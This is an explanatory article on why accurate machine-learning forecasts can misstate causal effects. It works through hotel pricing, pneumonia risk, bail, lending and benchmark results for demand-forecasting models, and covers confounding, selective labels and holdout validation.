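# Causal Inference and Prediction in Machine Learning: Pricing, Interventions and Policy Evaluation

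## What a predictive model estimates and what a decision needs

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as how many bookings a hotel would lose by raising its price or how many patients recover because they took a drug. Machine learning, in its most common commercial form, uses records to forecast outcomes, such as how many rooms the hotel will sell on a given night or whether a patient will recover. Managers and officials often use such forecasts as if they were estimates of effects. But the two quantities can differ widely, and even have opposite signs, when the forecasts are as accurate as the records allow, because the records reflect how people made past decisions. A hotel that charges more on busy nights, for example, will have records in which high prices and full rooms go together, even if raising the price on any given night would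 lose bookings.

### Forecasting an outcome from recorded inputs

Supervised learning is the kind of machine learning behind most of these forecasts. An analyst begins with cases for which the records hold both some inputs, X, and an outcome, Y. For a hotel, a case might be a single night, with the price, the weekday and the weather as inputs and the number of rooms sold as the outcome. An algorithm looks for a function of X that comes close to Y, and the analyst then checks the function on a test set, meaning cases that the algorithm did not use. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, describes the resulting function as an estimate of

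E[Y | X = x],

the average of Y among cases whose inputs equal x. A predictive model is a model of this kind.

The model predicts an average because the inputs never fully determine the outcome. Suppose a hundred nights had identical recorded inputs, and the hotel sold 70 rooms on ninety of them and 20 rooms on the other ten. A forecaster who sees only those inputs has to give the same number for all hundred nights. The mean, 65, has the smallest average squared error, even though the hotel did not sell exactly 65 rooms on any of those nights. Linear regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks estimate the function in different ways, but they all approximate this mean when the analyst fits them by minimizing squared error.

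These methods assume very little. Athey names two conditions, that the cases are independent of one another and that X and Y have the same joint distribution in the test set as in the training data. Neither condition concerns why X and Y are related, so an analyst can forecast sales well without any theory of why guests book. This is a large part of the methods' appeal, but it also means that the model's forecast for a price of €150 only estimates sales on nights when the hotel, for whatever reason, charged €150.

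### The outcome an action would cause

A hotel manager choosing tonight's price wants to know how many rooms would sell at €150 and how many would sell at €100 instead. Statisticians write Y(z) for the outcome a case would have if someone set the decision to z, and call Y(100) and Y(150) the night's potential outcomes. The causal effect of charging €150 rather than €100 that night is Y(150) − Y(100). Holland (1986) made the point in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause that could have acted in its place.

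The hotel charges one price for the night, so its records can hold only one of the night's potential outcomes. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Even comparing a room before and after someone flicks a light switch shows the effect of the flick only if the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland remarks that a light which had been going on and off by itself would make that assumption harder to believe. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot repeat the same year without it, so no one can observe how the child would have done otherwise.

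Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, give a small retail example. A campus shop sells a hoodie at $20 on some days and $28 on others. Each day has two potential demands, one per price, and the shop observes only the one at the price it charged. They invent the missing demands for six days so that readers can compare the two.

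| Day | Price charged | Hoodies sold | Would have sold at the other price (never observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $28 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $28 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | $20 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | $20 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | $28 | 0 | 1 |

On the three days it charged $20, the shop sold an average of 4/3 hoodies a day. If it had charged $20 on all six days, the average would have been 7/6. On the three days it charged $28, it sold an average of 1/3 a day, and the average would have been 1/6 if it had charged $28 on all six. The shop can't calculate 7/6 or 1/6 from its sales records, because both depend on the last column, and quite different numbers in that column would also be consistent with those records.

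Holland's statistical solution to the problem is to estimate the average effect over many cases instead of the effect for a single case. For the hotel, this average is E[Y(150)] − E[Y(100)]. Nights priced at €150 can then provide information about sales at that price, and other nights about sales at €100, provided that the two groups of nights are comparable, which is the main difficulty in causal inference.

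Another common notation for the same average comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes do(Z = z), or do(z) for short, for setting the decision Z to the value z, as opposed to finding that it has that value. E[Y | do(Z = z)] is the average outcome if someone enforced z on the whole population. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the do notation and the potential outcome describe the same thing, so E[Y | do(Z = z)] = E[Y(z)]. A predictive model with the price as its input instead estimates E[Y | Z = z], the average among cases in which the decision happened to be z.

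These averages come apart when there is a confounder, a factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. Demand is the usual confounder of price, since it affects how many guests book and also what the hotel decides to charge. Bertsimas and Kallus call the resulting gap the confounding error:

confounding error at z = E[Y | Z = z] − E[Y(z)].

For the hoodie, the confounding error is 4/3 − 7/6 = 1/6 at $20 and 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 at $28. If the shop had set each day's price at random, then apart from price the $20 days and the $28 days would have differed only by chance, and over enough days the error would have shrunk to zero. This is why the field values experiments so highly.

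Economists usually report the effect of a price as a price elasticity, the percentage change in sales caused by a 1 per cent change in price. With an elasticity of −2, a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by 2 per cent. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of the work of the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, equates an interest in the elasticity of demand with an interest in the causal effect of price on demand. A percentage that an analyst reads off a forecast is therefore an elasticity only if confounding does not distort the comparison between prices.

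### A hotel that charges more on busy nights

Athey uses hotels to show the difference. Hotels rarely publish their occupancy, but their prices are on comparison sites, so a chain that wants to know how full its competitors are can forecast their occupancy from their prices. It will find that higher prices go with fuller hotels, because hotels raise their prices as they fill up, and this association is useful for the forecast. The chain may also want to know what would happen to its own occupancy if it reprogrammed its pricing software to charge 5 per cent more in every circumstance. The association still holds, but it is no guide to that decision.

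Hotel managers raise prices when demand is high, which produces a positive correlation between prices and sales that *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* describes as widely documented in the industry. The paper analyzes about 60,000 bookings over some 14 months at nine European hotels. When it isolates price changes that were plausibly unrelated to demand at that moment, the estimated elasticities are negative.

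A hypothetical example shows how much the two answers can differ. A hotel has 120 rooms and records of 200 nights, 100 quiet and 100 busy. The manager could usually, but not always, tell which kind of night was coming and priced accordingly. Every quiet night would sell 50 rooms at €100 or 20 at €150, and every busy night would sell 100 rooms at €100 or 70 at €150. The hotel never fills up, so sales equal demand.

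| Kind of night | Nights at €100 | Rooms sold per night at €100 | Nights at €150 | Rooms sold per night at €150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Busy | 10 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Now suppose that an analyst has the price and the sales for each night but no record of which nights were busy. The best forecast from price alone is the average at each price:

- at €100: (90 × 50 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 55 rooms
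- at €150: (10 × 20 + 90 × 70) / 100 = 65 rooms

Raising the price from €100 to €150 reduces sales by 30 rooms a night, whether the night is quiet or busy. Half of the 200 nights are quiet and half are busy, so a hotel that charged one price on all of them would sell (50 + 100) / 2 = 75 rooms a night at €100 and (20 + 70) / 2 = 45 at €150. Anyone who reads the forecast as an effect will wrongly conclude that the increase sells 10 more rooms a night.

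| | €100 | €150 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales on nights that had this price, E[Y \| Z = z] | 55 | 65 | +10 |
| Average sales if all nights had this price, E[Y(z)] | 75 | 45 | −30 |
| Confounding error | −20 | +20 | +40 |
| Nightly revenue according to the forecast | €5,500 | €9,750 | +€4,250 |
| Nightly revenue if all nights had this price | €7,500 | €6,750 | −€750 |

A manager who has to post a single price for the year and trusts the forecast will choose €150 and expect €9,750 a night, but the hotel will take only €6,750. It would have taken €7,500 at €100, so the mistake costs €750 a night, or 10% of revenue at the better price. The forecast gets the sign of the price elasticity wrong as well as its size. Measured as the change in log rooms sold divided by the change in log price, which is standard for a price change this large, the elasticity is about +0.4 in the forecast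 and about −1.3 in truth. The manager's old practice brought in €7,625 a night, more than either flat price, because the manager knew something about each night that the analyst's records leave out.

The confounding error also differs from the forecast errors. On the 100 nights at €150, the hotel sold 5 rooms more than the forecast of 65 on 90 nights and 45 fewer on the other 10, so the forecast errors average zero. If the hotel charged €150 every night, it would sell an average of 45 rooms. Sales on the 100 nights were 25 rooms above that average on 90 nights and 25 below it on 10, an average difference of +20. An analyst can calculate the forecast errors from the records, but cannot calculate the 45 without knowing which nights were busy.

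The forecast is still correct for nights that the manager prices in the old way. If next month's list shows €150 for some night, that night is probably busy, because nine in ten nights at €150 were. Its expected sales are 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 rooms, as forecast, and the hotel could safely use that number to decide how many cleaners to hire. Once the hotel charges €150 every night, the price no longer indicates which nights are busy. Only half of the nights at that price are, so expected sales are 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45. A quiet night at €150 still sells 20 rooms and a busy one still sells 70, but the new policy changes the mixture of nights found at each price, and the forecast depends on that mixture. Pearl describes the general distinction: standard statistical methods work as long as the conditions that produced the data stay the same, while causal analysis deals with what happens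 when someone changes them.

Records from more hotels would not help if all their managers priced in this way. *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in models that pool data from many shops or products. If past prices reflect information about demand, a pooled predictor may fail to learn how sales respond to price. A column marking the busy nights would help because the analyst could then compare prices within each kind of night, as in the calculation of 75 and 45. With real records, this step also requires assuming unconfoundedness and overlap.

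### How the distinction arose

Economists ran into the problem while trying to measure demand curves. In *Economic Cycles* (1914), Henry L. Moore related percentage changes in the prices of goods to percentage changes in their quantities. For crops, larger supplies went with lower prices, as in the textbooks. For pig iron, larger quantities went with higher prices, and Moore presented this upward slope as the law of demand for a typical producers' good. According to *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), a journal editorial on this history, Moore argued that such curves described the "average changes that society is actually undergoing" and were therefore more useful for prediction than a theorist's demand curve.

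In a 1915 review of Moore's book, Philip Wright wrote that if iron makers doubled or quadrupled their output in the confident expectation that prices would rise in proportion, Moore "would not stand high as a prophet among producers of pig iron". Wright explained that rainfall, Moore's main source of economic fluctuations, changes the supply of crops but changes the demand for iron, through its effect on business conditions.

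Wright's book on tariffs in 1928 turned the argument into equations, in an appendix that most economists credit with introducing instrumental variables, a way of isolating price changes that demand did not cause. In the editorial's modern notation, with prices and quantities in logarithms, demand at price p is D(p) = αp + U and supply is S(p) = βp + V. Here α is the elasticity of demand and β that of supply, while U and V stand for everything else that shifts demand and supply. The market settles at the price where the two are equal:

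P = (U − V) / (β − α).

The price depends partly on the shift in demand, U, so the two move together even though the price does not cause the shift. If only supply varies and U stays at zero, every recorded pair of price and quantity lies on the demand curve, Y = αP. This is roughly true of the crops. If only demand varies and V stays at zero, every pair lies on the supply curve, Y = βP, which slopes upwards. Moore's curve for pig iron was probably closer to a supply curve. When both supply and demand vary, the recorded pairs follow neither curve.

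Statisticians reached the same idea through agricultural experiments. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), a translation of a 1923 Polish article by Jerzy Neyman, assumes that each crop variety has an unknown "potential yield" on each of a field's equal plots. Neyman represented each variety as an urn containing one ball per plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from the others, because a farmer who sows one variety on a plot cannot observe what another would have yielded there. Few statisticians took up this idea for decades. A 1974 paper by Donald Rubin then used potential outcomes to define causal questions in general, including those in non-randomised studies, and Holland credits it as the first to apply the ideas to the study of causation.

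*Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) quotes the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in 1930 used one symbol for any imaginable price and another for the price the market actually reached. The simultaneous equations models that later dominated economics included only the observed quantities. Potential outcomes returned to the field around 1990, in studies that evaluated public programmes.

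Pearl introduced the do notation in 1995, together with rules for using a causal diagram to work out whether an effect can be determined from observational data. In the hotel's diagram, arrows run from the kind of night to both the price and the rooms sold, and from the price to the rooms sold. Setting the price regardless of the kind of night means deleting the arrow between them and leaving the others in place, which changed average sales at €150 from 65 to 45. Imbens doubts that such diagrams add much to empirical work in economics, but he regards the difference between the two notations as fairly minor when defining an effect. He thinks it is harder to draw a diagram and convince other people that the missing arrows should be missing.

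## Deciding whether a forecast is enough

The hotel's forecast led to the wrong price, but it would have been a good guide to how many cleaners to hire. Economists call a hiring decision like this a prediction policy problem. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. A commuter who sees clouds in the morning needs to know how likely rain is to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

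### How the payoff of a decision divides

Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, a known function of both. Kleinberg and colleagues write the change in payoff from doing slightly more of the action as

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term, which they call prediction, is how much the action changes the payoff if the outcome stays the same. Its size usually depends on the outcome, Y, so the decision maker has to forecast Y. The second term, causation, is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by how much the action changes the outcome.

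Suppose the commuter loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. The umbrella doesn't change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0 and the causation term is zero. If the chance of rain is p, the expected gain from the umbrella is 10p − 1, and the commuter should take it whenever p is above 10%. Now suppose the region loses 5 units by holding a rain dance and gains 100 if it rains. The loss from the dance is the same whether or not it rains, so no forecast is needed to calculate it. The expected gain from the dance is 100 × ∂Y/∂X₀ − 5, which is positive only if the dance raises the chance of rain by more than 5 percentage points, and a forecast of 60% rain doesn't show whether it does.

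Many real actions are a choice between acting (1) and not acting (0), and for these the gain can be written with potential outcomes:

gain = π(1, Y(1)) − π(0, Y(0)).

A forecast of Y(0), the outcome without the action, is enough if the action does not change the outcome, so that Y(1), the outcome with the action, equals Y(0). It is also enough if the action's effect is already known well enough to calculate Y(1) from Y(0). Otherwise, the effect has to be estimated.

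### Four questions about a decision and its records

A manager or official can apply this reasoning by asking, in order:

1. Does the action change the outcome that the model forecasts?
2. Would knowing that outcome settle the payoff of acting?
3. Do the recorded outcomes already contain the effects of past actions?
4. Did past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome?

| Action | 1. Changes the outcome? | 2. Outcome settles the payoff? | 3. Past actions in the records | 4. Cases with no outcome | The decision needs |
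|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order stock | No | Yes | Old discounts | Customers who found the shelf empty | A forecast |
| Discount stock | Yes | No | Old discounts | Customers who found the shelf empty | An effect |
| Inspect a restaurant | No, for violations already there | Yes | Earlier inspections | Restaurants nobody inspected | A forecast |
| Train its staff | Yes | No | Earlier training | Restaurants nobody inspected | An effect |
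| Detain a defendant or release them | Yes, by a roughly known amount | Mostly | Earlier support | Detained defendants | A forecast |
| Offer a defendant support | Yes, by an unknown amount | No | Earlier support | Detained defendants | An effect |

A shop buys coats for €30, sells them for €100 and throws away any left at the end of the season. Its forecast gives a 20% chance each to a demand of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 coats. The eleventh coat has a 40% chance of selling, so its expected revenue is €40, which is more than it costs, and the shop should order it. The twelfth has an expected revenue of only €20. The best order is therefore 11 coats, one more than the average forecast. To decide whether to offer a 20% discount, the shop has to know how many more people would buy at the lower price, which depends on the price elasticity. However, a demand curve distorted by confounding can sometimes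 still lead to a good price.

Restaurant inspections are less clear-cut. Athey describes a contest that the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues helped cities design, in which entrants predicted health code violations so that cities could send inspectors where they were most needed. A forecast is the right tool for finding violations that already exist. It isn't enough for deciding where to train staff to prevent future violations, because training will do little for a kitchen whose problem is a broken drain. If a city also inspects to frighten owners into cleaning up, the inspection changes the outcome too, and the city needs to know its effect. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people may change their behaviour when regulators change the algorithms that direct monitoring.

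For defendants awaiting trial, whether a forecast is enough depends on how much people already know about the effect of the action. A defendant in jail cannot miss the trial and has little opportunity to commit a crime outside, so a judge knows roughly what detention does to those two risks but needs a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. (How much harm to a legally innocent person is acceptable is a separate question that a forecast cannot settle.) Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that officials use the same risk scores to recommend supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring in one place and counselling in another. Its effects are much less certain. A judge who knows that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court still doesn't know whether a counsellor would reduce it to 10% or leave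 it at 30%. If the court also cares about crime after the trial, a forecast is not enough even for detention, because time in jail may change what people do later.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and the others treated at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method, which produced readable rules, produced a rule predicting that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

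Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

To see why this matters for the decision, suppose that 5% of these patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home, and that 11% of other patients die. The forecast of 5% is accurate as long as hospitals go on treating asthma as an emergency. A hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would pick the patients with asthma first, and their death rate would quadruple. The forecast mixes the treated and the untreated:

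E[Y | X = x] = (share treated) × (average outcome of the treated) + (share untreated) × (average outcome of the untreated),

where each average is among past patients with characteristics x. The hospital needs the average outcome if it sent all such patients home, E[Y(home) | X = x]. When nearly everyone with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain almost no information about it.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each characteristic. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The researchers rejected the neural networks because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they couldn't see what similar errors the networks contained. They chose logistic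 regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern, because they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is the reason. This is hard to check because none of the 46 characteristics in the data describes treatment. Setting the asthma weight to zero by hand treats patients with asthma as average, but they are at much higher risk than average without hospital care, and the right weight cannot be estimated from the data.

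Courts have a similar problem. If a city introduces services that help defendants get to court, a model trained on older records will overestimate today's risk of nonappearance. Liu and colleagues cite critics who call the results "zombie predictions". *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) traces the habit of ignoring past decisions to the prediction policy framing, in which analysts train models to match observed outcomes without considering how the decisions affected those outcomes.

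### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

A past decision can also prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* separates this problem from the effects of past treatment and gives the example of child welfare, where agencies learn whether a child goes into foster care only for the cases they chose to investigate. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, since a recorded outcome is called a label in machine learning. If D = 1 marks the cases where the decision allowed the outcome to be seen, a model trained on them estimates P(Y | X, D = 1) rather than P(Y | X), as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. The two can differ when the decision-maker acted on something missing from the records, such as an applicant's manner in an interview.

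D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would refuse, the company could tell from the repayment records who was right. It had no such records for loans that an officer had refused and the model would approve, because those loans were never made.

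Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those defaulted, a rate of 10%. The model would also approve 600, of whom the officers approved 500 and turned down 100. Of the 500, 30 defaulted. If all 100 people the officers turned down would have repaid, the model's default rate is 30/600, or 5%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 130/600, or about 22%. The records are therefore consistent with the model being much better than the officers or much worse.

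To narrow this range, the lender has to assume something about the 100. It could assume that they would default as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics, which requires that officers approved some applicants of each kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under such assumptions, but only bounds when the decision maker may have used unrecorded information. A randomised trial that gives some officers the model's advice would show whether the advice improves their decisions. D'Amour explains that the trial would still give only bounds on how the model would do alone, because the model might approve people whom officers in both groups refused.

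The missing outcomes can sometimes be estimated in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. If one judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would approximate the rate for all defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, had no such judge, so they extrapolated from the more lenient of 268 judges in New York City, using 595,186 cases. They found that an algorithm trained on released defendants would recommend release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Using released defendants alone gave a figure 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes made little difference to this measure. However, New York's judges released 73% of defendants, and a lender that refuses most of its applicants would have far more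 missing outcomes to estimate.

### What forecasts can do without an effect

Kleinberg and colleagues developed the framework because they thought economists were neglecting useful forecasts. Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, which pays about $15,000 per operation. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. In a test set of 32,695 patients, about 4% died in that period, but the rate was 24% among the riskiest 10% and 44% among the riskiest 1%. They estimated that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery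 for some 38,500 people who would have lived, more than three-quarters of those whose operations would be reallocated.

The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients stood to gain more from a new joint, and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. One weakness is that the model was trained only on people who had the operation. Its risk estimates for the patients who would replace the riskiest ones could be too low if surgeons had passed those patients over for signs of frailty that insurance claims do not show.

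A forecast can also be enough when an action is known to work for nearly everyone. Liu and colleagues discuss a programme in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a large cash subsidy. If the money almost always prevents homelessness, the programme only has to find the people who would otherwise lose their homes. Confidence that the subsidy works has to come from an experiment or from knowledge of how people become homeless, not from the forecast.

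Effects are also harder to estimate than risks. Suppose that 10% of untreated people have a bad outcome. With a sample of 1,000 of them, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) of the estimated risk is about 1 percentage point. In an experiment that randomly splits 1,000 people into two equal groups to test a programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 1.8 points, almost as large as the 2-point effect. Measuring how the effect varies between kinds of people takes far more data. An organisation with a few hundred records and no experiment may therefore do better with a good forecast of risk than with a noisy estimate of who benefits, provided that the people at high risk are also the ones its programme tends to help.

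## Why accurate forecasts do not show that an effect is right

A manager who has only a forecasting model can still use it to estimate the effect of a price change, by comparing its forecasts at tonight's price and at a price 10% higher. Good accuracy on a test set does not show that this estimate is right, because the test set normally comes from the same records as the training data, and the same people set the prices in both, for the same reasons. Any link between price and unrecorded demand will appear in both, and a model that uses the link will do better on the test than a model with the correct effect of price.

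### The price slope that forecasts best

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, illustrate the problem with two equations for a product's weekly sales, q, and its price, p:

log q = β log p + ξ

log p = −δξ + ν

Here β is the true price elasticity, and ξ is demand that the records leave out, such as the effect of a local event. The number δ measures how the retailer responds to that demand. If it is positive, the retailer discounts more deeply when demand is strong. Everything else that moves the price, such as the wholesale cost, is in ν, which is unrelated to ξ. (The original also adds random noise to sales, which makes every forecast worse by the same amount.)

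An analyst who has only prices and sales fits a line to log q and log p. The slope with the smallest squared error is Cov(log p, log q) / Var(log p). Substituting the first equation turns this into β + Cov(log p, ξ) / Var(log p), and the second equation implies that Cov(log p, ξ) = −δVar(ξ). The result is

fitted slope = β − δVar(ξ) / Var(log p).

Suppose β = −2, δ = 0.5, Var(ξ) = 0.04 and Var(ν) = 0.01. Then Var(log p) = 0.5² × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the fitted slope is −2 − 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.02 = −3. The true slope leaves ξ unexplained, which has a variance of 0.04. The fitted slope leaves log q + 3 log p = 0.5ξ + ν, which has a variance of 0.02. The fitted slope therefore explains 90% of the variation in log sales, and the true slope explains 80%. The same is true in new weeks if the retailer sets prices in the same way, so an analyst who chooses the slope that forecasts better will choose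 −3.

Say the shop sells 100 packs a week at €10 and pays €6 for each, for a profit of €400. With a slope of −3, cutting the price to €9 should raise sales to about 137 packs and profit to about €410. With the true slope of −2, the shop sells about 123 packs and makes about €370.

If the retailer instead raises prices when demand is strong, as the hotel did, δ is negative and the error is in the opposite direction. If the price also rarely changes for reasons other than demand, the fitted slope can even be positive, as it was for the hotel and is in the last column below.

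| | δ = 0.5, Var(ν) = 0.01 | δ = −0.5, Var(ν) = 0.01 | δ = −0.25, Var(ν) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fitted slope | −3 | −1 | +0.86 |
| Variance the true slope leaves unexplained | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance the fitted slope leaves unexplained | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

In each column, the fitted slope's advantage equals the square of its error multiplied by Var(log p), so for a given spread of prices, a larger error gives a larger advantage. Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The Sense and Non-Sense of Holdout Sample Validation*, proved that the biased estimate forecasts held-out data better whenever the same confounding is present in that data. Researchers had often overlooked this. The paper's web appendix lists 26 marketing studies that both corrected for confounding and tested their models on held-out data.

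Ebbes and colleagues recommend testing on cases where price is unrelated to unrecorded demand, for example because the shop set it at random. In the example with a fitted slope of −3, random prices with the same spread would give an unexplained variance of 0.04 for the true slope and 0.04 + 1² × 0.02 = 0.06 for the fitted slope. In one of their simulations, the mean squared error on ordinary held-out data was 0.42 for the uncorrected model and 0.51 for the corrected one. When the held-out prices were unconfounded, the uncorrected model's error rose to 0.60 and the corrected model's stayed at 0.51.

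### Tests on tissues, crackers and cereals

Hong and colleagues tested whether current models make this error in practice. Most of these are foundation models, which developers train once on many datasets. A user can then supply a new dataset as examples without training a model. TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabFM work on tables, and Chronos-2 works on time series. CCPFN also works on tables, but its developers trained it to predict the effects of actions, using simulated data in which the inputs include every confounder. Hong and colleagues also tested LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, and double machine learning, which removes the parts of price and sales that recorded characteristics predict and then relates what is left. In the basic comparison, only double machine learning received instruments, which are variables that shift the price and have no other connection with sales.

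The main tests use a simulated market for facial tissues, in which the sales at every price are known. The simulation covers 40 products in 731 stores over 156 weeks, with prices and promotions modelled on real store records. It produced five datasets, each in two versions. In the confounded version, but not the other, discounts deepen when unrecorded demand is high. All other random values in the simulation are the same in both.

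The models learned from the first 140 weeks and forecast the last 16. The forecast error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by total sales. The researchers then raised or lowered the price of one product or brand by 10% in 32 scenarios. The counterfactual error, expressed on the same scale, compares the predicted percentage change in sales with the true one. In the confounded market, assuming sales never respond to price gives a counterfactual error of 0.144. Even someone who knew the true demand would get 0.042, because the recorded prices are rounded.

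| Model | Forecast error, confounded | Counterfactual error, confounded | Counterfactual error, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.335 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| TabPFN | 0.353 | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.358 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Double machine learning, with instruments | 0.362 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.409 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| TabFM | 0.411 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| CCPFN | 0.415 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

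The three best forecasters in the confounded market had the three largest errors in the estimated effect of price. The comparison between methods is not fair, because LightGBM learned from all 102,340 store-weeks and TabFM can take only 400, but it shows how badly a user could go wrong by picking the model with the best forecasts. Confounding is not the only source of error, since Chronos-2, TabFM and CCPFN did no better without it. A possible reason is that these three models respond too weakly to price in general, and confounding partly offsets this because it exaggerates the response in this market.

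The researchers also varied the amount of data, from 100 store-weeks up to the full set for the models that could handle it. In the confounded market, more data generally improved the forecasts, but the counterfactual error of every model without instruments stayed flat or rose. Without confounding, both errors generally fell. More data does not remove the bias from confounding because the slope formula does not include the sample size. In the worked example, the fitted slope is wrong by 1, and its standard error is about 1/√n for n independent weeks. The 95% confidence interval therefore narrows around the wrong value, running from about −3.2 to −2.8 after 100 weeks and from −3.02 to −2.98 after 10,000 weeks.

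The researchers used real sales records for snack crackers and breakfast cereals from Dominick's Finer Foods, a supermarket chain, with 60 products in each category and just over 80 stores. The true effects of price changes are unknown, so they checked only whether each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise. The table gives the share of cases in which each model did.

| Model | Crackers: forecast error | Crackers: predicted a fall | Cereals: forecast error | Cereals: predicted a fall |
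|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 83.4% | 0.499 | 94.2% |
| TabPFN | 0.383 | 84.4% | 0.380 | 78.8% |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 91.5% | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 85.2% | 0.413 | 89.2% |
| Double machine learning, with instruments | 0.463 | 100% | 0.442 | 100% |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 84.4% | 0.494 | 86.9% |

Chronos-2 forecast cracker sales best but got the direction of the price effect right least often. On cereals, it forecast worst but got the direction right more often than any other model without instruments. The perfect scores for double machine learning are less impressive than they look, because the researchers estimated one set of price effects for all the products in a category, so getting a single sign right is nearly enough to score 100%. Direction is also a weak test, since slopes of −1 and −3 would both pass when the true slope is −2.

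### Inputs that improve the forecast and worsen the effect

Since instruments help to recover the effect of price, an analyst might simply add them to a forecasting model as extra columns. Hong and colleagues tried this with the raw instruments, which were the product's cost to the chain and a random number that influenced the depth of each promotion. They also tried adding residuals, meaning the part of the price that the instruments and other recorded inputs don't explain. These are the results in the confounded market:

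| Model | Forecast error: none / residuals / raw | Counterfactual error: none / residuals / raw |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.335 / 0.301 / 0.306 | 0.092 / 0.064 / 0.153 |
| TabPFN | 0.353 / 0.325 / 0.329 | 0.094 / 0.052 / 0.193 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.409 / 0.381 / 0.354 | 0.077 / 0.052 / 0.179 |
| TabFM | 0.411 / 0.365 / 0.363 | 0.064 / 0.059 / 0.123 |
| CCPFN | 0.415 / 0.389 / 0.407 | 0.075 / 0.080 / 0.128 |
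| Chronos-2 | 0.358 / 0.344 / 0.393 | 0.083 / 0.079 / 0.088 |

Adding raw instruments increased the counterfactual error of every model. For LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICLv2, the error was larger than if price were assumed to have no effect. Yet raw instruments improved the forecasts of every model except Chronos-2, so an analyst who relied on forecast error would usually add them. The choice would be less clear if residuals were also an option. Raw instruments gave the best forecasts for TabICLv2 and, by a very small margin, for TabFM, while residuals were slightly better for the other models.

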